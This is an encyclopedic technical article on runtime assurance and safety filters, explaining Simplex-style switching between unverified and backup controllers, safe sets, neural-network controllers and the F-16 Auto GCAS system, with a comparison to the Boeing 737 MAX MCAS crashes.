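# Runtime assurance and correct-by-construction enforcement for AI-controlled systems

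## How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a machine safe when its controller has not been proved safe. The controller can be a person, complex control software or a neural network. A second, much simpler mechanism checks every command before it reaches the machine and overrides any that would put the machine in a state it couldn't recover from. In May 2016, such a mechanism pulled an F-16 out of a dive after its student pilot passed out.

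Runtime assurance exists because techniques for verifying a new kind of controller have historically arrived years to decades after the controller itself (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*), and neural networks are often too complex for any rigorous guarantee. The method leaves the complex controller unverified and verifies the guard instead. Many fields have developed the idea separately, so it has many names, including emergency braking, sandboxing, active safety, shielding and safety filtering.

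### The parts and the loop

The physical system is the car, aircraft or robot arm. The primary controller runs it nearly all the time and is capable, but nobody has verified it to the standard the job requires. The backup controller is simple and does one thing, such as braking to a halt or pulling an aircraft up. A monitor determines whether to override the primary controller. The monitor and the override mechanism together are called a safety filter.

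Each cycle begins with sensors measuring the system's state, which includes its position, its speed and whatever else matters for predicting what it will do next. The primary controller reads the state and proposes a command. Before the command reaches the motors or brakes, the monitor uses a model of the system to predict the state that the command would produce one step later. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the command passes unaltered. If not, the filter sends the backup controller's command instead, though some designs send the safe command closest to the proposed one. The cycle then repeats, ten times a second in the simulations that Hobbs and colleagues ran.

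The monitor therefore allows a good deal of risky-looking behaviour. It does not assess style or efficiency, and it intervenes only when a command would leave no chance of rescuing the system. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on vehicles and drones that run on large general-purpose models, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues call this a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the skill, but its commands take effect only while the conditions for safety hold.

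Verification shows that a system meets its written requirements. Validation shows that a system meeting those requirements is what its users need. Testing runs the system on chosen cases and gives evidence about those cases. Civil aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it is expected about once in a billion flight hours or less often, and no test programme can fly that many hours. Assurance is justified confidence based on all this evidence.

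A system is correct by construction when the method used to produce it guarantees that it meets its specification, given a stated model of the world. The specification states precisely what must always or never happen. The engineer derives the controller or filter from the specification and the model, often by computer, instead of building it first and checking it afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues call the automatic version formal synthesis. The system can still be unsafe if the specification or the model is wrong.

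### Why "not crashed yet" is not "safe"

Hobbs and colleagues explain the central idea with a car heading straight for a wall. The car's position is x₁, with the wall at 0, so x₁ is negative until the car reaches the wall. Its speed towards the wall is x₂, which the brakes can reduce by at most 1 m/s every second. The requirement is x₁ ≤ 0, meaning the car may touch the wall but not go through it. The states that meet this requirement at a given moment form the constraint set.

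A car in the constraint set can still be doomed. Stopping from speed x₂ takes x₂²/2 metres at this rate of braking, and the car has −x₁ metres left. It can stop in time only if the first number is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

h = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

The states that pass this check make up the safe set for a car moving forwards. A car that is standing still or reversing is safe anywhere short of the wall. Eight metres from the wall, h is 16 − x₂², so the highest safe speed is 4 m/s. At 5 m/s the car would need 12.5 metres to stop. It has not yet violated the requirement, but even if the driver brakes fully at once, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 3 m/s. A monitor that waited for the requirement to fail would therefore act too late to prevent the crash.

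The derivation is also a small example of correctness by construction, because the speed limit follows from the requirement and the braking rate rather than from trial and error.

The safe set is useful because it is forward invariant, which means that once the state is in the set, it stays there for all later time. The constraint set lacks this property, because the car at 5 m/s is inside it but will leave whatever the control input. The safe set has the property under full braking, because each metre travelled lowers both −2x₁ and x₂² by 2, so h stays constant. A car on the edge of the safe set therefore stays on that edge as it brakes, and comes to rest at the wall.

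Whether a set of states is forward invariant depends on both the system and its controller. A car whose driver merely coasts will leave the safe set, so calling a set safe means little without specifying the controller. A filter can enforce at most the largest set that some available controller could keep invariant. Filters often use only part of that set, which is sound as long as the backup controller can keep the system inside that part.

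### Why the guarantee holds for any primary controller

Suppose the car is 8.5 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, which makes h equal to 1, and the primary controller commands full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the car would be moving at 4.1 m/s with 8.095 metres left, and h would be −0.62. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the backup controller brakes. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car is moving at 3.9 m/s with 8.105 metres left, and h is still 1. If the primary controller had commanded coasting instead, h would have been 0.2 and the monitor would have allowed the command.

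The general argument works the same way. Suppose the state is in the safe set. If the proposed command would keep it there, the filter lets the command through. If not, the backup takes over and, by forward invariance, keeps the state in the set. The next state is therefore in the set in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) proves a general version that covers many kinds of filter. Its only condition on the initial state is that the monitor must accept it, so the guarantee does not apply to a filter switched on eight metres out at 5 m/s.

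This argument does not depend on how the primary controller picks its commands, so it holds even if the controller is faulty or hostile. Engineers can also replace the controller without redoing the safety proof, which is very useful when the controller is a neural network that its makers keep retraining.

The guarantee covers only the stated harm, not whether the system completes its task. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves is perfectly safe but would not satisfy some customers. The filter will repeatedly overrule a primary controller that keeps pushing at the safety boundary, so Hobbs and colleagues insist that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because a filter adds cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for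 an attacker.

### Safe sets computed in advance or checked in operation

For the car, a line of algebra gives the whole safe set. The safe set of a real machine is rarely this easy to find, and there are two ways to proceed.

One approach is to compute the safe set before the system goes into service and store it. During operation, the monitor only has to look up whether the next state is in the set, which is fast, but computing the set beforehand is difficult. The standard exact method lays a grid over all possible states and works backwards from the failures, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 grid points, while six variables need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Methods that settle for a smaller safe set can handle more, but they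 also override some harmless commands.

The other way is for the monitor to simulate the backup manoeuvre in every control cycle. Starting from the state that the proposed command would lead to, it checks that the system would break no requirement during the manoeuvre and would end in a state known to be permanently safe. For a car, that state is a standstill short of the wall. For an aircraft it might be a circle that it can fly indefinitely, and for a spacecraft an orbit that stays clear of its neighbours. Because the final state is permanently safe, a simulation of a few seconds can support a claim about all future time. The monitor doesn't need to compute the whole safe set, because it only checks whether one particular state belongs to it.

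Simulation handles complicated machines and changing surroundings much better than a stored safe set does. If the wall moves, the monitor needs only its new position, whereas a stored safe set may have to be recomputed. Hobbs and colleagues note that the backup controller also no longer has to succeed every time, because if it fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the system can carry out the last one that passed the check. Even a neural network can therefore serve as the backup, since the monitor checks each manoeuvre before the system relies on it.

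The forecast is the weak point, because small errors in the model or the sensors grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre. A simulation also checks only a finite number of instants, so designers add margins in case the system breaks a requirement between two of them, which is possible in principle. In practice, designers combine simulation with a safe region computed beforehand. A larger region allows a shorter simulation during operation, because the backup has less far to go to reach it.

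### What every such guarantee assumes

These methods guarantee that a stated kind of failure will not happen under stated operating conditions. Hsu and colleagues say that people sometimes misread this as a promise of absolute safety, which no machine can deliver, and object to the methods on that basis. What these conditions include matters a great deal, and some of them are easy to overlook.

- The specification is right. A filter enforces what somebody wrote down, which may not be what they meant. "Maintain a safe distance", an example from Zheng and colleagues, has no exact meaning until somebody settles the context, the exceptions and the acceptable uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems.

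- The model is accurate enough. If the road is wet and the brakes manage 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, the car that was just safe at 4 m/s hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s. The usual remedy is to assume the worst within stated bounds. A filter designed for 0.8 m/s² would hold the car to about 3.6 m/s at eight metres, on dry days too. Other designs accept a small probability of failure, which gives more freedom but allows some crashes even when every assumption is true.

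- The state estimate is true. Most of the theory takes for granted that the monitor knows where the system is. A range sensor that reads eight metres when the wall is seven metres away defeats the check without any fault in the logic. Zheng and colleagues give the case of a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its picture of the scene: all later reasoning can be formally correct about a world that does not exist. If the primary controller relies on the same sensor, one fault disables both it and its safeguard, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

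- The backup works. Somebody has to verify the backup controller, or the check on its manoeuvres, along with the monitor and the switch between them. Hobbs and colleagues put the worry as "who checks the checker?" A second filter to guard the first would only raise the question again, so most designers keep these parts simple enough to prove or to test thoroughly. The brakes have to work too.

- The response comes in time. Half a second's delay at 4 m/s costs two metres, and a car that needed all eight then hits the wall at 2 m/s. Zheng and colleagues add that some properties take too long to evaluate inside the control loop, and that others depend on information which the monitor does not have while the system is running.

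- There is no route around the filter. The proof covers commands that pass through the check, and a command that reaches the machine some other way is outside it. In a car this is largely a question of wiring, and in software it becomes a question of access rights.

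## The Simplex architecture: switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture is the simplest form of runtime assurance, a switch between two controllers. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s to upgrade control software on machines already running. New software may control a machine better than the old, but it probably has undiscovered faults. Simplex therefore keeps a simple, trusted controller installed as a backup to the new one. Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

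### Checking the state instead of the command

Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose a programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct but can't prove a fast one. The fast program runs first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct regardless of who or what does the fast sorting.

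Commands to a machine are harder to check than sorted lists. There may be no way to determine whether a complex flight controller ordered the right rudder movement. Sha argues that the monitor only needs to check whether the backup could still stabilise the system after the command. If it could, the command goes ahead.

The unverified component can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button on a pump. Engineers can't verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise. Trust in the 747 laws came from more than 25 years of use rather than a proof, so "simple"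 here partly means well understood.

Sha requires a backup that works and runs on time, and proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup or the switch.

### Balancing a pendulum

Sha and Danbing Seto wrote a 1999 case study of an inverted pendulum, a standard test for controllers. The pendulum is a rod balanced on its lower end, and it falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it.

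Let x₁ be the rod's lean and x₂ its rate of change, both scaled so that the permitted range is −1 to 1. Near the upright position, and in suitable units of time, x₂ changes at the rate x₁ + u. The x₁ term comes from gravity, which tips the rod faster the further it leans, and u is the push from the motor. A simple backup controller pushes against both the lean and the motion, with u = −2x₁ − x₂. Then x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ − x₂, so the rod behaves like a weight on a damped spring, which always comes back to rest.

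Hobbs and colleagues analyse this spring system using the function

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

V is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and always falling under a given controller. Differentiating V shows that it falls at the rate 0.2x₁² + 2x₂² under the backup. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse within the permitted range. Since V cannot rise under the backup, a state inside the ellipse never leaves it. The ellipse is therefore a safe set for this backup, and Simplex papers usually call such a set the recoverable region. The guarantee holds only if the motor is strong enough, because near the edge of the ellipse the backup may need a push of about 2, twice the effect of gravity at the full permitted lean.

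The monitor works with h = 1 − V, which is positive inside the ellipse and zero at its edge. The backup takes over when h falls to a small margin ε. (Hobbs and colleagues print this condition the wrong way round, as h ≥ ε, although their explanation of it is correct.)

The margin ε has to be larger than the furthest h can fall between two checks, so its size depends on how often the monitor checks. For example, h is 0.23 at a lean of 0.6 and a rate of 0.5. If the primary controller then pushes the rod in the direction of its fall with u = 1, h reaches zero in about a fortieth of a second for a one-metre rod with its weight at the top. A monitor that checked only ten times a second could miss the crossing.

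### Enlarging the recoverable region

The ellipse leaves out some states that the backup could handle. At a lean of 0.8 and a rate of 0.5, V is 1.12, so the monitor would already have switched to the backup, although the backup would stop the rod at a lean of 0.91, within the permitted range. Such unneeded overrides, called nuisance interventions, waste the primary controller's abilities.

A monitor can avoid many of them by simulating the backup's path back into the ellipse during operation. To allow for uncertainty, it can compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system might get to, instead of simulating a single path. This is hard to do fast enough. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Johnson, Bak and colleagues, 2016) combined a region computed in advance with reachability calculations in real time. On an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, the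 verified region was more than twice as large as with the earlier method. The calculation also ran on small embedded processors like those a control system might have.

### Handing control back

After the backup takes over, the system needs a rule for when the primary controller may return. An unlatched system gives control back as soon as the condition for switching no longer holds. In the pendulum, if the backup takes over at h = 0.1, it soon raises h slightly above 0.1, and the system returns control to the primary controller, which may push h straight down again. This rapid alternation is called chattering, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out motors, interrupt other equipment and give passengers a rough ride.

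A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular state, or an operator deciding to switch back. Hysteresis, a common remedy for chattering, uses different thresholds for switching to the backup and switching back. The pendulum's backup might take over at h = 0.1 and return control only at h = 0.3. Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands near the edge of the region.

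The original Simplex was an extreme case of latching. The primary controller stayed disabled until a person turned it back on, so one bad command could end a mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control automatically and uses the interruption to retrain the neural-network primary controller.

In Phan and colleagues' simulated rover, the backup controller brakes to a halt, turns to a clear heading and moves away from the obstacle. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returns control to the network only once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. For other systems, Phan and colleagues simulate the network's behaviour over a short period ahead and return control to it if it would not trigger another switch.

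While the backup drives, the network runs in shadow mode. It keeps proposing commands, and a simulator computes their effects, but the rover never receives them. The training program heavily penalizes any command that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, and these periods produced about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the network without its safeguard from 1,000 starting points. It would have triggered the switch in 8 runs, down from 100 before, and it reached the target in 970, up from 865. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. All these runs used the same field of obstacles, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar surroundings.

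The second experiment tested a controller for an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. The controller can't remove insulin once it has delivered too much, so the backup can only turn off the pump. The network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 simulated test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. However, Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the network, so the result shows that retraining can repair a bad controller but gives little evidence of how much it would improve a good one.

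A further test, on an inverted pendulum, showed why the penalties matter. When the researchers replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacement, it still proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs. When they trained it on its own bad commands, with a penalty attached, it proposed none. A network that never trains on its own mistakes can stay permanently dependent on the safeguard that corrects them.

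### Using a backup that nobody has verified

Proving a backup controller safe in advance is manageable for a pendulum, but much harder for a group of aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, leave both controllers unverified and check their plans during operation. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.)

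In each cycle, the primary controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds a sequence of further commands meant to bring the system to safety. A decision module, which is the monitor in this design, accepts the whole sequence only if it is permanently safe, meaning that no step breaks a requirement and the system would stay safe if it repeated the last command forever. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence that passed.

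Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is always safe if it begins with a permanently safe sequence and the module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so they also prove that the primary controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, if the backup finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and if the module accepts every safe sequence.

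They tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks designed to prevent collisions between pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept a safe distance of 5,342 feet, but Black-Box Simplex disturbed the intended flight paths less because it let the aircraft come as close as 1,600 feet. Fifteen aircraft crossed the circle in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

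These results depend on the simulation being both accurate and fast. The aircraft model had no random disturbances, so each check followed only one possible future. Mehmood and colleagues did allow for sensor errors or disturbances with seven simple robots, and the check took about two milliseconds, but the robots' equations were much simpler than the aircraft's. Speed could also be a problem. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen in turn, it would cover only about seven seconds of each aircraft's flight in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. If the check ran out of time, the system would stay safe by following the stored sequence, but the primary controller would have to hand over control more often.

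*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) classifies Black-Box Simplex as safe only if the backup can recover from every permitted state. This seems too harsh, since the safety theorem has no such condition. The theorem doesn't include it because the module never accepts a sequence that leads to an unrecoverable state.

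### Learning when to switch

Miller and colleagues looked for a switching rule that would use the primary controller as much as possible. One popular rule simulates the primary controller for a few seconds and lets it continue if nothing goes wrong. This rule is unsafe because the simulation may end just before a crash that the backup can no longer prevent.

Switching to the backup at the edge of its recoverable region is safe but can be far too cautious. For example, a primary controller might move a system back and forth between two states forever without harm, while the backup would cause a crash if it took over in the second state. The second state is then outside the backup's recoverable region, so a monitor using that region would never let the primary controller act.

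Their alternative is to train a neural network to choose between the controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. It earns 1 point for each step that uses the primary controller and a large penalty for an unsafe state. Each later step counts for less, by a factor γ slightly below 1, so the rewards of a whole run can never total more than 1/(1 − γ). In a model with n states, the penalty is

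−1 / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

Dividing by γⁿ makes the penalty large enough to outweigh all possible rewards even if the crash comes late. Miller and colleagues prove that the best policy under this scheme is safe whenever a safe policy exists.

The theorem applies to the exact best policy, which training may not find. The researchers therefore tested the network after each round of training and kept the best-performing of the versions that had stayed safe. They then ran 100 randomised simulations of each scenario to compare this network with a rule based on reachable sets. The table gives the share of time each rule used the primary controller.

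| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned rule did better in three scenarios and worse in two. Miller and colleagues attribute the worse results to training that found a safe policy but not the best one. Neither rule caused a safety violation in these runs, but a hundred runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of around 3%, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft.

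A more basic drawback is that the learned rule can depend on how this primary controller behaves. In the miniature example, leaving the primary controller in charge in the second state is safe only because, in the model, it returns the system to the first state. If engineers retrained the controller and it did something else there, the system could crash. The ordinary Simplex rule gives up some performance to avoid that dependence.

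### Proving the switch correct

The Simplex argument is short, but a designer can still get the details wrong, especially the delay between checks. In 2024, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center published proofs for drones that they had checked with a theorem prover, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, prove a general result about switching that treats the primary controller as a black box. (UAS are unmanned aircraft systems.) The system always stays safe if the designer can prove that:

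- it starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition for using the primary controller holds or the backup can safely take over;
- it stays safe while the primary controller runs, including between checks, and the backup can safely take over whenever the monitor's condition fails;
- it stays safe for as long as the backup then runs.

A second result covers systems that return control to the primary controller. It also requires the monitor's condition for using the primary controller to hold again when the backup gives up control.

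In one example from Slagel and colleagues, a drone must stay inside a circular airspace. The primary controller flies it within an inner circle, and if it leaves that circle, the backup turns it round and flies it back to the centre. The ring between the inner circle and the boundary must be at least as wide as the distance the drone covers before the monitor notices it has left the inner circle, plus twice its turning radius. At 25 m/s, with checks every half second and a turning radius of 50 metres, the ring must be at least 112.5 metres wide. In another example, where one drone follows another, the researchers discovered during the proof that they needed an upper limit on the time between checks.

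The proofs in these examples assume a maximum speed, so the primary controller is not a complete black box. For systems that hand control back, the researchers provide another rule for proving that the backup can restore the conditions for normal flight. A proof using this rule shows only that at least one possible run restores them, so it does not guarantee that the primary controller will get control back.

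## Automatic overrides in piloted aircraft: Auto GCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is runtime assurance with a human pilot as the primary controller. The US Air Force introduced it on F-16 fighters in 2014. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a very different automatic function, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people.

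### The rescue of May 2016

On 5 May 2016, a trainee from an allied air force was practising combat manoeuvres in an F-16 over Arizona while his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, flew a second F-16. The trainee passed out in a turn at more than 400 knots and nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

O'Sullivan radioed "two recover" at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000. A warning voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet. At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS took control, rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. Hobbs and colleagues write that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the Air Force account, says it descended below 4,400 feet. The two figures are consistent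 if the second is measured from sea level.

The trainee remembered waking to the word "recover", seeing the ground coming very fast and pulling up at once. Thuloweit reported in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the automatic recovery had already begun by then. The system had started it while he was unconscious, and the manufacturer's account, Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, adds that he made the pull stronger as he woke. O'Sullivan couldn't tell from outside whether the trainee or the system had pulled up until he watched the cockpit recording after the flight.

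### Predicting the recovery

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if its backup manoeuvre began immediately. It uses GPS to locate the aircraft on a digital map of ground heights, then compares the predicted path with the terrain ahead plus a safety buffer. The pilot keeps full control until the path touches the buffer. The autopilot then rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, handing control back once the aircraft will clear the ground.

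A simplified calculation shows how late the system can wait. Suppose an aircraft with its wings already level is diving at an angle γ below the horizontal and pulls 5 g at a constant speed v. Before it levels out, it loses a height of

(v²/g) × ln((5 − cos γ)/4),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. At 800 feet per second, or about 470 knots, a 45-degree dive costs about 1,400 feet and a 60-degree dive about 2,300 feet. Twice the speed costs four times the height. The real system also has to allow for the time it takes to roll upright, which matters most if the aircraft is upside down.

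The F-16 version uses only this one manoeuvre, though a more elaborate system could calculate the best escape for each situation. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and it needs little computing power, which is scarce on older aircraft. Pilots also know what to expect, because they learn the same recovery in training. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity strongly improved pilots' opinion of the system.

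Other designs have more manoeuvres to choose from. Auto ACAS, the related system for preventing collisions between aircraft, has nine, and experimental versions of Auto GCAS for small drones and cargo aircraft have three or more. Systems with several manoeuvres commonly wait until only one would still work and then carry it out, which leaves the pilot in control as long as possible.

### How pilots set the limit for a nuisance

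Fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose, so a system that pulled up whenever the ground was close would be useless to them. The developers called an automatic recovery nuisance-free if it began after an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so they needed to know when alert pilots pull up.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, they rated the timing of the recovery, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The researchers measured timing as "time available", which is zero when a recovery starts so late that the aircraft just scrapes the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available.

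In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 850 feet in 1.5 seconds. Over flat ground, the system would therefore have to start its recovery between roughly 2,250 feet, above which the pilot may find it a nuisance, and 1,400 feet, below which the aircraft would hit the ground. Errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path all have to fit within that band, so accurate terrain data helps prevent unnecessary interruptions as well as crashes.

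No single buffer suits every flight, so pilots can choose between two protection levels. "Norm" has enough margin for most flying, while "min" has smaller buffers for very low flight and protects less. Pilots can also start a recovery themselves, interrupt one that the system has started, or turn the system off. Having an off switch made pilots trust the system more.

Pilots' trust in the system was also fragile. One pilot told psychologists studying it that a single false "fly-up", an automatic recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch it off. A false alarm can therefore lead to deaths on a later flight, when the system is needed but has been switched off. Lift doors, by contrast, should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds.

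### Why preventing collisions comes last

Auto GCAS had three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because an F-16 is rarely about to hit the ground, and the rest of the time an override can only do harm or interfere. Hobbs and colleagues call the order critical to the system's acceptance.

"Do no harm" means the recovery must not exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand, or leave the aircraft out of control. For example, the system must not activate during aerial refuelling, because a sudden pull-up could cause a collision with the tanker. It also stays inactive when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is already very high. A hard pull could then make the aircraft uncontrollable. If the speed is too low for a recovery, the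 system alerts the pilot.

Under the "do not interfere" requirement, the system must not activate during landing, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground. It must also let pilots attack ground targets, fly in close formation and practise air combat. These requirements leave deliberate gaps. A pilot who becomes disoriented at very low speed, or who has turned the system off, has no automatic protection against hitting the ground.

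Faulty data is a more serious problem, because an override based on the wrong orientation could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore has hardware and software tests meant to stop any single failure from causing such a disaster. In general, such tests can look for readings outside a reasonable range or a missing "heartbeat", a regular signal that a component is still working. If a subsystem that Auto GCAS depends on has failed, the system must not start a recovery, which leaves the aircraft no safer than an F-16 without Auto GCAS but avoids adding a new hazard.

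### The record in service

The technology worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data that later proved inadequate. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision and found that the original analysis had counted accidents but not hours flown, so it could not give accident rates. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

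Further testing ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If those fly-ups were typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. They also provide little evidence about emergencies in which the system never starts a recovery, for instance because the aircraft is flying too slowly.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This count, from AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is the highest official Air Force figure. It must be more recent than Wetsig's count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, written when the latest confirmed save was from July 2020. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The system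 has already saved more lives than the 10 the Air Force had expected it to save over the remaining service life of the F-16.

AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type, but it gives no method for the figure and no count of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. Without that count, the 12 saved pilots do not show what share of these crashes the system prevents. Mapes found the same weakness, a missing denominator, in the early accident data. Hobbs and colleagues mention a "98% reliability" that raised test pilots' trust, but a system's reliability is not the same as the share of crashes it can prevent.

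Crashes of aircraft without the system can't settle the matter either. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared off the island's east coast, before Taiwan had installed Auto GCAS on its fleet. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that lawmakers then pressed the air force to speed up installation. However, the air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash, and Auto GCAS may not help an aircraft whose computers have failed.

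The evidence is enough to show that Auto GCAS has saved pilots. Israel is fitting it to its F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, and the US Navy plans to install it on its F/A-18E/Fs and EA-18s, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce extra lift, which makes the control column easier to pull back. Certification rules require the column to become harder to pull as the angle of attack rises, to discourage the pilot from raising the nose until the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to restore the required feel. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push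 the nose down when the angle of attack was high.

MCAS was a handling-qualities function, not a runtime assurance system. It did not predict whether the pilots' commands would lead to a crash, and it had no verified manoeuvre to bring the aircraft to safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, could not entirely rule out that MCAS also worked as stall protection. Even if it did, it would have lacked the checks that define runtime assurance. The crashes are still relevant because they show what can happen when an automatic function acts against the pilots on false information.

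Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS used only that sensor on this flight. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept countering it until they lost control. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and landed safely.

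On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019) recorded a left sensor reading of 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. This crew also switched off the motor, but then could not move the tail back by hand. Electric control later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian final report attributed the sensor failure to an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird strike more likely and wanted more attention to the crew's actions.

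### What made MCAS dangerous

The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS read only one at a time. Comparing the two would have exposed the fault on both flights. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Auto GCAS also depends on sensors that can fail, but its designers considered how a false reading could make the recovery cause a crash, and required the system to stay inactive after such a failure.

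Repeated activations of MCAS could also move the tail much further than the limit for a single activation. According to the final report on the aircraft by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing's first version could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation and dropped the g-force condition. When the pilots countered MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, it stopped, but it could start again five seconds after they released them.

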